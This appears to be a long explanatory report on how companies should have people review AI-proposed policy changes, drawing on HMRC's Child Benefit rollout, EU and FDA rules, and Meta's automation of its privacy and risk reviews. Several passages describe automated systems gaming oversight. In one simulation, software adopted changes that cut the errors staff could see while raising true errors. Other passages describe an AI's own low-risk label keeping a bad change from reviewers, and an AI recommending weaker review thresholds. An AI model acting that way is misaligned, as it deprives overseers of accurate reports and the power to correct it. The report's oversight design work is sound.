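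The two reviewers should also have different knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching errors depends on how detectable they are and on the reviewer's ability to recognise them, and that organisations often need to divide oversight among several roles. For the retailer's support chats, a lawyer and a support manager would probably make a better pair than two lawyers.

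### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If a company could tell from an AI's confidence which recommendations were likely to be wrong, it could send only those to reviewers and give them more time for each. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect after their visual-puzzle experiment, using the answers of 20 people who had seen the AI's probabilities on every puzzle. They accepted the AI's answer when it clearly favoured one option and used the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%, but the share of the AI's mistakes that were corrected fell from 37.5% to 31%.

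Seeing less advice may also make some people more willing to accept it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that advised on only some. With the selective AI, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, while others tended to accept less. But the advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

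The main weakness of selective referral is that an AI can report high confidence in a wrong answer. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases to a person, because it may not detect them or may have no mechanism for referring them. In Alrajeh's test, reviewers who were sent only the citations with a confidence below 0.8 would have seen 9% of the false ones. A company with too few reviewers to check every change should therefore select changes for review by how much harm they could do, not by the AI's confidence alone.

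### What to put in the review file

The experiments support some parts of a review file, but the rest are based on common sense. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that showing people reasons against the AI's answer when their trust in it was high reduced inappropriate reliance. This supports including the strongest case against a change in the file, although the experiment did not involve company policies.

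The file should also let reviewers say that they can't tell, because a reviewer who can choose only "approve" or "reject" cannot report that the file lacks the necessary evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which AI advice reduced the share of answers that withheld judgement by about 33 percentage points. Raising the stakes made no clear difference to this effect.

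The file for the retailer's plan to keep support chats for two years and train a model on them could contain the following, in this order.

| Item | Contents for the support chats | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text side by side | "90 days" next to "two years", with the old and new settings of the deletion job | Judgement |
| Sources to open | The privacy notice, the relevant law and a random sample of chats with names removed | Experiment: Kim and colleagues |
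| People affected | How many customers, and how many chats contain card numbers or medical details | Judgement |
| The reviewer's own answer | Yes, no or can't tell, with reasons | Experiments: Agudo and colleagues on judging first; *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* on withholding judgement |
| The AI's recommendation | Its reasons, with a link to the source for each claim | Experiments on the order and the links; judgement on the rest |
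| The strongest case against | Customers were promised deletion after 90 days, and deleting the chats later won't remove what the model learned | Experiment on a different task: *Adjust for Trust* |
| The option of doing nothing | Keep the 90-day limit and do without the new model, with the cost of doing so | Judgement |
| The final answer | What changed since the first answer, and which evidence changed it | Judgement |

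The options include doing nothing because a reviewer who sees only the AI's proposal may spend the whole review improving it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related criticism that current cognitive forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. This is an argument about how to design decision aids, and it doesn't show that listing more options would prevent errors.

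Someone outside the team that wants the change should write the case against it. If the AI that drafted the change also writes the objections, it may leave the same fact out of both. The two reviewers should record their first answers without seeing each other's, and the support manager should read the actual chats instead of an AI summary.

Preparing all this could take hours, which is too long for correcting an address in the privacy notice. For that change, the reviewer would need only the old and new text and a document confirming the address.

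## Which policy changes need approval before they take effect, and from whom?

A person should approve a policy change in advance if it could seriously harm people, affect many people at once, or cause damage the company can't repair. A person should also approve any change that loosens a protection, is of a new kind for the company, raises an unsettled legal question, or weakens the review process. Minor changes can take effect automatically, as long as the software logs them.

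No regulator has specified which policy changes need approval before they take effect, or from whom. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to assess regularly where human review is most appropriate, but leaves the decision to them. A company therefore has to set its own criteria based on what can go wrong.

### A dropped check at HMRC

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has a fraud process that compares Child Benefit claims with airline travel data to find claimants who have been out of the UK for more than 12 weeks. A pilot in 2024 prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments. For the first full rollout, in August 2025, HMRC removed an early check of payroll tax records, which can show that a claimant is working in the UK, and stopped payments to thousands of people who were entitled to them.

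By October, HMRC had suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants, over 8,000 of them eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC had made key decisions without enough scrutiny and without formally assessing their risks. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) adds that staffing problems contributed to the error.

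An AI system could easily have recommended this change, because removing a check makes a process cheaper, though nothing in these accounts suggests that one did. The rollout saved £60 million, so anyone who looked only at the savings would have called it a success.

### Seven tests

The HMRC case illustrates most of the questions a company should ask, including whether the change could cause someone to lose money, work, privacy or a legal right, and how many people it would affect in this way. The number matters only if the change could harm people. Correcting an address in a privacy notice, for example, reaches every customer without harming them.

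Reversing a policy change may not undo the harm it caused. HMRC brought back the payroll check within weeks and reinstated some payments automatically, but families had already gone without the money.

Changes that loosen a protection need more scrutiny than changes that tighten one, because the harm from loosening is harder to see. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated software that changes a lender's screening rules after a regulator reinterprets them. The rules flag risky clients, for example when someone on an official list owns at least 25% of a company. Staff in the simulation checked every flag but only 5% of the clients the rules had cleared, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed risks.

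When the software adopted any change that reduced these visible errors, 309 of its 550 changes increased the true number of errors. In 49 of 90 runs, the final rules missed more than 10% of the clients they should have flagged. False alarms often fell only because the rules flagged fewer people.

Akhtyamov then required each change to pass a test on past cases with known answers. A change had to reduce the targeted error significantly and introduce errors in no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers. One proposal would have stopped treating an official listing as a reason to flag a client. It removed 287 false alarms but introduced errors in 864 of 6,696 correct answers, so it failed. The software adopted only 144 of 7,449 proposals under this test, and none of the 144 increased errors.

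That perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Akhtyamov audited the changes on cases very similar to those in the test and used no language model. The comparison between the two methods is more informative, and it suggests that a company shouldn't judge a looser rule by the complaints it receives.

Whether a change loosens protection also depends on whom the rule protects. A lower fraud threshold protects the retailer better against thieves but makes honest customers more likely to be wrongly suspended. The retailer should count this as loosening because the customers have no say in it.

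Whether a change needs approval depends partly on whether it is new to the company, because earlier results may not apply to it. HMRC's pilot included a payroll check, so its results were a poor guide to a rollout without one. Old test cases are even less useful when the law has changed. In one version of Akhtyamov's simulation, the test still used answers that were correct before the law was reinterpreted. It rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly the right change. Someone must first write down what the new law requires, and a backtest can't show whether that person has understood it.

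A policy change needs a lawyer's approval if the law behind it is unsettled or easy to misread. For example, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk under the AI Act, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). An AI system might still recommend moving a CV-screening tool out of the high-risk category because a recruiter makes the final decision, and an engineer could easily find that argument convincing.

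The final question is whether the change weakens review itself. Suppose an AI system recommends that changes affecting fewer than 500 customers no longer need approval. This harms nobody on the day it takes effect, but afterwards a change that affects 499 customers can go through without anyone reviewing it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, includes changes to human oversight and safety thresholds among those that can alter a system's risk.

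The most worrying test result should decide the level of review. If a company scored each test from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores, a change with one 5 and six 1s would score about 1.6 and look harmless. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) similarly argues that when banks assess the risks of AI agents, low scores elsewhere should not offset a serious risk such as the power to take irreversible actions.

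### Why the AI's own risk label is not enough

If an AI system's risk label determines who reviews its proposals, one mistake can both produce a bad change and keep it from the person who would have caught it. Without the information that the retailer's support chats contain card numbers, a model will write a poor data protection impact assessment and probably label the change low-risk too. The model's confidence is no better a guide, as Alrajeh's test of legal citations showed.

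Even very accurate labeling can miss dangerous changes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes a year, 50 of which could do serious harm. If it correctly labels 45 of those 50 and all 950 harmless changes, its overall accuracy is 99.5%, but the other five dangerous changes still take effect without review.

The company should set the level of review using facts it can check without asking the model, such as which setting the change alters, what data it covers, how many accounts it affects in a backtest, and whether it touches approvals or logs. The AI's label can still be useful if it can raise the level of review, which takes some extra time, but never lower it.

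Not every policy change should go to a person for review. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that telling users about every update to an AI system would overload them with unimportant information. They propose thresholds for which changes to disclose, and reviewers need similar thresholds for which changes to review.

### Three levels of review

Three levels are enough for most companies.

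| Level | Changes it covers | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a log | No real effect on people, easy to reverse, and either routine or within limits that people have already approved | Software tests the change and records the old rule, the new rule, the reason and the result |
| One qualified approver | A limited effect that the company can repair, under settled law | Someone who understands the main risk approves, alters or rejects the change |
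| Joint approval | Serious, widespread or irreparable harm; a substantial loss of protection; unsettled law; weaker review | Two or more people with different knowledge each approve their own part, and any of them can stop the change |

Meta similarly distinguishes low-risk product changes from novel ones. Where the law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the approvers should see it before they approve the change.

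The log should make it hard to hide a change. In Akhtyamov's design, the software writes a record before each change takes effect and links it mathematically to the previous record, so anyone checking the log can detect a deleted or reordered entry. The log shows what changed and when, but not whether the change was a good idea, so someone should check a sample of the automatic changes.

Sorting changes this way also gives reviewers more time for the important ones. Suppose the retailer's AI system proposes 200 changes a month. Of these, 150 take effect automatically, 40 take one person half an hour each, and ten take three people three hours each, for a total of 110 hours. Joint approval of all 200 would take 1,800 hours, and the reviewers would soon start skimming.

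### Who approves what

Each approver should certify something specific that they can check. A lawyer's signature under the word "approved" could mean that the lawyer examined the data or assumed someone else had.

| Kind of change | Approver | What each one certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a notice, with no change in practice | Compliance officer | The text matches what the company does |
| Longer retention or a new use of personal data | Compliance officer and domain expert | Compliance officer: the law and the company's promises allow it. Domain expert: the file describes the data correctly |
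| Wider access to personal data | Domain expert, joined by the compliance officer if the data are sensitive | Domain expert: these staff need the data for their work. Compliance officer: the law allows them to see it |
| A threshold for suspending or refusing people | Risk manager, domain expert and compliance officer | Risk manager: the benefit justifies the expected number of wrong decisions. Domain expert: the past cases in the backtest are typical and correctly labelled. Compliance officer: affected people will get the human review the law requires |
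| The risk classification of an AI system | Compliance officer and domain expert | Compliance officer: the legal category is right. Domain expert: staff really use the system as the file describes |
| Approval limits, logs or sampling | Compliance officer and risk manager, neither from the team that benefits | Compliance officer: the company can still show who approved what. Risk manager: errors that the old control caught will still come to light |

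For any change to software, the system owner should also confirm that the new setting matches the policy text and that the company can restore the old one. The data protection officer advises on changes that affect personal data but shouldn't approve them, because the role has to stay independent.

People often disagree about a change because they are answering different questions. A risk manager may accept 300 wrongful suspensions to stop fraud, while the compliance officer finds that nobody is available to review them. With separate certificates, the compliance officer's finding stays visible even if the risk manager accepts the change.

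### The retailer's three changes

The tests give a different result for each of the retailer's proposals.

| Test | (a) Correct an address in the privacy notice | (b) Keep support chats for two years to train a model | (c) Suspend accounts at a fraud score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on rights | None if the address is right | Loss of privacy | Loss of an account, and of income for traders |
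| People reached | All readers, without harm | Everyone who uses support | 5,000 account holders at first |
| Can the company undo the harm? | Yes | Not fully, once it has trained the model | Partly; lost sales and customers may not return |
| Loosens or tightens | Neither | Loosens | Loosens protection for honest customers |
| New to the company? | No | Yes, a new purpose | A familiar rule at an untried setting |
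| Unsettled law? | No | Possibly, on the new purpose | Possibly, on how serious a suspension is |
| Weakens review? | No | No | Possibly, if analysts get more cases than they can handle |
| Level | Automatic, with a log | Joint approval | Joint approval |

A new contact address for privacy requests can take effect without approval only if the software can match it with an official record. Otherwise the compliance officer should check it first, since a wrong address could send customers' requests to a stranger.

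The compliance officer and the support manager should both sign off on change (b). The compliance officer would have to refuse while the privacy notice still promises deletion after 90 days, however useful the model might be. The support manager would refuse if the file wrongly stated that the chats contain no card numbers.

Change (c) shows why the approvers should look inside a total. Suppose the fraud analyst splits the backtest of the 5,000 accounts by score.

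| Fraud score | Accounts suspended | Fraudulent | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 to 0.90 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 (10%) |
| 0.80 to 0.84 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 (60%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.84 to 0.80 would suspend 2,000 more accounts, of which 1,200 (60%) belong to innocent people. Stopping at 0.84 would catch 77% of the fraudulent accounts in the whole range with only 20% of the wrongful suspensions. The approvers could accept 0.84 and reject the further reduction, but they would miss that option if the form offered only a yes or no to 0.80.

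### Why a later appeal does not replace review of the rule

Appeals, which the retailer might cite as a safeguard, could still leave many innocent customers suspended. If 40% of the 1,200 appeal and staff correctly restore 90% of those accounts, 432 people get their accounts back and 768 stay suspended. Meanwhile, the rule keeps suspending new customers whose scores fall in the same range.

Claimants could prove their eligibility to HMRC, but some found this difficult or stressful. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout between August 2025 and February 2026. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. Changes to the process offered wider protection than individual claims could. HMRC restored the payroll check, and when it relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending any payments.

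Appeals also reveal only one kind of mistake, because innocent customers who lose their accounts complain but fraudsters whom the rule misses don't. Nobody can appeal against change (b) without knowing how the company uses the chats.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which can lead to redesigning the system. An appeal is a form of real-time oversight, but it also helps with systemic oversight if someone counts the successful appeals and reports them to the people who approved the rule. The retailer needs an appeal process in any case, because even with a good threshold it will suspend some innocent people.

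### Changes authorised in advance

A company can avoid repeated approvals by approving a range of future changes once, along with the test each change must pass. Regulators already do this for some AI systems.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*. The assessment checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. Under the Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider (usually the company that built the system) didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in the original assessment don't count. The European Commission's *Recital 128* specifies that the provider must have both planned and assessed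 these changes.

Even an ordinary settings change may be a substantial modification. CERRE describes a hypothetical retailer whose HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights in a hiring tool and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may affect the system's risk even though nobody has changed its code or training data. CERRE doesn't say whether this is a substantial modification, because that depends partly on what the vendor planned for. If it is, the retailer takes on the legal duties of a provider, so the compliance officer should ask whether the vendor's assessment covered the new cut-off before approving it.

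It is still unclear which updates after release are substantial, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a decision framework to identify them. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, and they wouldn't cover the retailer's fraud score.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for medical AI. A manufacturer seeking permission to sell a device can submit a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts: the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol must set acceptance criteria in advance. The 2025 version keeps these three parts.

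Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, points out that if a modification fails its acceptance criteria, the guidance recommends recording the failure and not implementing the modification. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may need new permission and can face legal action.

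The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, however, providers of most listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, assess their own compliance without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which gives them a reason to define it broadly. If a company uses this method for its own policies, someone outside the team that wants the changes should approve the plan.

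The retailer could, for example, let its AI system move the fraud threshold anywhere between 0.88 and 0.92. Each change would have to pass a backtest showing that it would wrongly suspend no more than 20 extra customers and wouldn't widen the gap between groups. The limits must apply to the total movement since people last approved the threshold. If they covered only the size of each step, ten changes of 0.01 could take the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 without anyone approving it.

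A plan can also leave out effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the ratings to set alarm limits on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate but may make the second less reliable, because the ratings no longer mean what they did. The retailer's system owner should therefore list every program that uses the fraud score before anyone approves a range.

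### A proposal from regulated finance

The 2026 paper by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI laboratory, sets out a fuller procedure for banks. Incidents, near misses and deliberate attacks on the system lead to proposed policy changes, which staff test on past or synthetic data or in an isolated copy of the system. The bank accepts a change only with evidence, the owner's approval, regression checks and a rollback plan. Regression checks look for cases that the old rule handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

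If the fraud threshold were lowered from 0.90 to 0.84, the evidence would be the backtest and the owner might be the head of fraud. A regression check would identify the 300 innocent customers who would lose their accounts. The rollback plan would need a list of every account suspended under the new threshold, because resetting the threshold to 0.90 wouldn't automatically reopen those accounts.

The proposal also makes the team that owns the policy responsible for the work and a risk committee accountable for the result. Model risk specialists, legal staff, compliance staff and business managers give advice, while internal audit checks the process without running it. This division is clear, but it gives compliance staff less power than joint approval would, because the committee can ignore their advice. The compliance officer should have to sign off on any change that could break the law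 or a promise to customers.

In a simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, 200 credit-scoring components assessed two equally creditworthy groups, one of which had sparse credit records. Each component treated applicants with the same score equally, but gave lower scores to people whose records left more uncertainty. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, although every component passed its own fairness check. Policy changes could combine in a similar way, so a reviewer should also periodically review the total effect of recent approvals.

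The researchers built the simulation to illustrate this problem, but it doesn't estimate how common it is in real banks. They present the whole design as a research agenda and say it is not evidence that Santander uses such a system. The design's four conditions are sensible, but nobody has shown how many bad changes they would stop.

### When a change cannot wait

Strict approval can delay changes that protect people. In Akhtyamov's simulation of a moderate change to the ownership threshold, an engineer who installed the correct rule after 2,000 alerts allowed 295 more errors than an immediate update would have, while software that had to pass the automatic test allowed 82 more than an immediate update. Akhtyamov chose the length of the engineer's delay, so the simulation shows that waiting adds errors but not how many it would add in practice.

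A strict test can also block the right change. In the hardest version of the simulation, the correct replacement altered so many results that random noise alone pushed it past the 0.5% limit on new errors. In five of ten runs, the software never adopted the replacement, and on average the software allowed more errors than the delayed engineer did. Doubling the limit solved the problem in all ten runs.

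The best reply to this objection is to let urgent protective changes take effect first and review them within a fixed time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues similarly require human approval to give an AI agent more authority, but let the bank reduce or suspend that authority immediately. Suppose the retailer's AI system detects unusual downloads from the chat archive and recommends closing access for a group of staff. The software could close access at once, and the compliance officer and support manager could review the decision within one working day.

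This exception should cover only temporary changes that reduce what staff or software can do with people's data or accounts. HMRC was protecting public money when it suspended payments, and a retailer could call almost any fraud rule protective. During a fraud attack, the retailer could hold suspicious orders for a few hours while a risk manager reviews them, which would do less harm than suspending the customers' accounts.

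The company also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody completes the review in time. A hold on orders should expire, so that customers aren't kept waiting because a reviewer is away. If access to a leaking archive has been closed, it should stay closed while the decision goes to someone more senior, because automatic expiry would reopen the leak.

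## What happened when Meta automated most of its privacy and risk reviews?

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began replacing human review of most product changes with software that gives an immediate answer. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether this protects users better or worse than before, because Meta has published no error rate for the system and no regulator appears to have published findings on it. The system's design is better documented, and it gives the team proposing a change a lot of control over how closely anyone examines that change.

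In Meta's system, people propose changes and software approves them, which reverses the usual roles. Many of the changes are ordinary product features, but some are policy changes, such as new rules on how users may share content.

### The process before and after

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, published by the US public broadcaster NPR in May 2025, uses internal documents to describe a change in Meta's "privacy and integrity reviews". According to the article, human assessors used to carry out almost all of these reviews. They considered whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content.

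| Step | Earlier process | Process in the 2025 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the risks | Assessors discuss what could go wrong | The product team fills in a questionnaire, and an AI system usually gives an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements |
| Permission to launch | The assessors approve the change | The team confirms that it has met the requirements |
| Human review | For almost every change | For some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wants more feedback |

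The product team decides whether to ask for the human review in the last row. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed.

According to the documents, Meta planned to automate "up to 90%" of its risk assessments soon. It hasn't published the share it has reached. The figure also counts all assessments equally, regardless of how much harm a mistake could do. Most updates to an app are probably trivial, so a company could automate 90% of its reviews and still have people examine every dangerous change, if it could identify those changes in advance.

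Small sorting errors add up at Meta's size. The company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, a March 2026 company post by Protti. If, for example, the software cleared 27,000 of 30,000 reviews and 1% of those were high-risk, 270 high-risk changes a year would reach users before any human reviewer had seen them.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would keep human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents showed it was also considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Both could be true, since a change to a teenager's account may be as minor as a new icon. But a person or an automated system still has to distinguish minor changes from riskier ones, such as a feature that lets strangers message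 the teenager.

The new process may affect users in the EU less than users elsewhere. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and user data in the EU. The announcement did not rule out using the same software in Ireland.

### Meta's account

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, accused NPR of mischaracterising the plan. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said in an online discussion reported by IAPP. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applied rules that people had written in advance. For example, staff could write standard rules for deleting data, and software could check each new product against them. If the software flagged a problem or found an issue the rules did not cover, the case would go to a person.

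In a LinkedIn post that June, Sherman said the tool flags the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product but does not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*.

This is a reasonable defence of the simplest cases. It resembles the UK regulator's draft view that software which only applies a human's rule makes no decision of its own. If the rule requires every new product to delete location data after 30 days, a program can check the setting more reliably than a tired reviewer. The defence is weaker when the software has to work out which rules apply. A product team might describe a feature as "friend suggestions based on shared places", and the system must recognise that this involves location data. If it doesn't, the team never sees the deletion rule, just as if a reviewer had wrongly cleared the feature.

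In a March 2026 post, Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, described a wider role for AI. It now fills in documents, looks for problems in product proposals and code, and tracks changes in privacy law. It usually does "a first pass", while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases. Protti added that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

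It does not say whether an expert checks each result before launch or only a selection of results afterwards. Meta would still have a human in the loop for every change only in the first case.

### The objections

Several current and former employees told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

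Krieger accepted that automation could streamline the reviews, up to a point. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, thought a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with people to check it. The former insiders were less worried about automation than about handing the first judgement to people whose employer rewards them for launching quickly.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue against automating these reviews at all, on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. In their view, AI can only repeat patterns in earlier assessments, whereas a good assessment looks for new risks. Software that learned from Meta's past decisions would also learn to approve the kinds of harmful products that Meta has approved before. They add that a reviewer has to understand the society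 in which people will use a product. Facebook once let advertisers choose which racial groups saw housing adverts, and a purely technical review might have found nothing wrong with that feature.

The claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong, because even the small models in Zheng and colleagues' test found some of the risks that agencies had recorded. But the models missed most of those risks, so EPIC has good reason to distrust an instant decision, even if newer models do better. The argument about Meta's history depends on how the company built its software, which Meta has not explained in detail. If Sherman is right that people wrote the rules, the software will repeat past approvals only where those rules lead to the same decisions.

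EPIC's own evidence also shows the limits of human approval. An internal Meta policy allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had its chief ethicist. A careful company would put roughly the same experts on an approval panel, yet they approved a rule they should have rejected at first reading. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji blame Meta's leaders for putting engagement before safety. If they are right, bringing back human assessors would not protect users unless those assessors had the power to refuse what the leaders wanted.

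In the UK, charities and other critics took their concerns to Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. The Act requires platforms to carry out "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children. Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), a joint letter, asked Ofcom to state that assessments produced wholly or mainly by automation would not normally meet this standard. It also suggested that Meta might have to assess the risks of changing its review process, which is a sensible step before any change that could weaken review.

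Ofcom replied that it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions*). A signature makes someone answerable for the assessment, but it doesn't show how much of it that person wrote or checked.

### The cuts to the risk team

In October 2025 Protti told Meta's risk division that the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas, because it had replaced manual reviews with "a more consistent and automated process". *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that a Meta spokesman confirmed the cuts but that Protti's memo gave no number. The New York Times reported that the cuts affected more than 100 employees, according to *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025). Some of them may have moved to other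 jobs at Meta.

The Week reported that, at that time, AI reviewed low-risk updates and people audited them later, while people still reviewed products with high or novel risk. Reports attributed the cuts partly to executives' frustration that the risk team was slowing product development.

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the passages of the memo that reporters quoted refer to automation, not AI. Protti may have meant AI as well, but ordinary software could have replaced some of the work. The cuts don't prove that reviews got worse, since Meta has not said how many reviewers remain or how many cases each one handles. But if a smaller staff takes longer to review a project, product teams could become less likely to request a manual review.

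### What the FTC order requires

Meta is under closer legal supervision than most companies. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains the new terms, which last at least 20 years.

Before Meta introduces a new or modified product, service or practice that involves personal data, it must conduct a privacy review and record the outcome. If the change creates a material risk, Meta must also write a statement that covers the data, the notice to users, the risks and the safeguards. The statement must also list any other known safeguards Meta decided not to use and explain why. The order's examples of material risk include completely new products, products for minors, and uses of health or financial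 data.

The order does not require a human reviewer for any of this. It mentions "manual reviews" only as one way to monitor outside developers, and it directs Meta to update its privacy programme when more efficient technology becomes available. Automating reviews therefore does not in itself violate the order. But Meta must still produce the written statement for a new product for children, even if it calls the product low-risk and has software draft the statement.

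The order also doesn't cover much of what the human assessors used to consider. It defines "integrity" as protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. Meta's integrity reviews instead cover topics such as violent content and false claims, so Meta could automate these reviews without affecting most of its duties to the FTC.

The order does require people to take responsibility later. Every quarter, Mark Zuckerberg and the designated compliance officers must certify that the privacy programme complies with the order in all material respects. According to an FTC fact sheet, this exposes Zuckerberg personally to civil and criminal penalties. But in certifying, he may rely on personal knowledge, certificates from staff, incident reports and a summary of the reviews that found a material risk. A change that the software wrongly labelled low-risk would be missing from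 that summary and would appear only in an appendix that lists every privacy decision, probably among thousands of others.

The stronger check is an outside assessment every two years. Meta selects the assessor, but the FTC can reject the choice. Meta can dismiss the assessor only if most members of a committee of independent directors agree. The assessor must test how well the privacy programme works, identify its weaknesses and describe the evidence. The assessor may not base any finding mainly on what Meta's managers say. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through the two years, the assessor must judge the new version separately.

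Meta's switch to automated review is a change of this kind. Under the order's deadlines, the assessment covering most of the time since the switch is due between about the end of 2026 and mid-2027. It will go to the FTC, but the order doesn't require Meta to publish it.

### What nobody has measured

Protti's memo claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes", and the March 2026 post claimed "dramatically better outcomes". Neither the post nor the published parts of the memo gave figures. To support these claims, Meta would have to compare how often the software clears changes that experts would have stopped with how often its human assessors missed a serious risk under the old process. The second figure is just as important because the old process also approved products that caused harm.

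Meta has released figures for its AI content moderation, a separate system that is easily confused with its automated privacy and risk reviews. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports the company's claim that language models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its content rules. Meta plans to use them for more than 90% of moderation for some types of content by the end of 2026. Those models judge individual posts, so their error rate doesn't show whether other software can predict how a new feature will affect users.

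No one has established that automated review caused Meta's later privacy failures. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) mentions a recent breach at Instagram but does not connect it to the product reviews.

In another case, Meta suspended a programme that monitored employees' laptops after it exposed private messages and performance data to other staff. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* reports that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, admitted the rollout had not met the standards set by Meta's privacy review. The article doesn't say whether a person or a program conducted the review. Either way, the standards seem to have existed, and the programme went ahead without meeting them. A company should therefore have someone outside the product team confirm that it has met the requirements, at least for sensitive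 data.

An outside audit of Meta may provide more public evidence. In August 2026 a US judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harms to young people. An independent auditor will check the required safety measures and publish summaries, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*. The audit covers measures such as age checks and time limits for teenagers, so it may not examine the automated reviews. But Meta has accepted public summaries of this audit, and it could do the same for its risk reviews.

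### Who labels a change, and who can call in a person

A change can reach a human reviewer at Meta in two ways. According to NPR's documents, the product team can ask for a human review, and according to Sherman, the software refers problems it flags or cannot handle. Both routes depend heavily on what the team writes in the questionnaire.

Suppose the retailer used the same system for its plan to keep support chats for two years and train a model on them. The product manager has to state on a form whether the data include payment details and, having never read the chats, answers no in good faith. The software therefore flags no payment problem, and the product manager sees no reason to request a human review. The support manager, who knows the chats contain card numbers, never hears about the proposal. The audit may not uncover the mistake until the company has trained the model.

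Software could help here by checking the questionnaire answers against the data and the code. It could do this for every change, while human assessors could not do it for tens of thousands of reviews a year. Meta's tool already looks for problems in code, so the company may have built part of such a check, but Protti's post does not say that the tool compares the code with the questionnaire. Without that comparison, Meta is letting the people who want a change decide how risky it is.

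People outside the product team should also be able to demand a human review. At the retailer, the compliance officer and the support manager should each be able to see a list of pending changes and stop the release of any of them until a person has reviewed it. They should not have to prove first that the change is dangerous, because the review is meant to determine that.

People who slow down a launch also need some protection from those who want it to go ahead. Under the FTC order, Meta can remove its designated compliance officers from that role only if most of its independent privacy committee approves. The order gives no similar protection to a product manager who asks for a human review, and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

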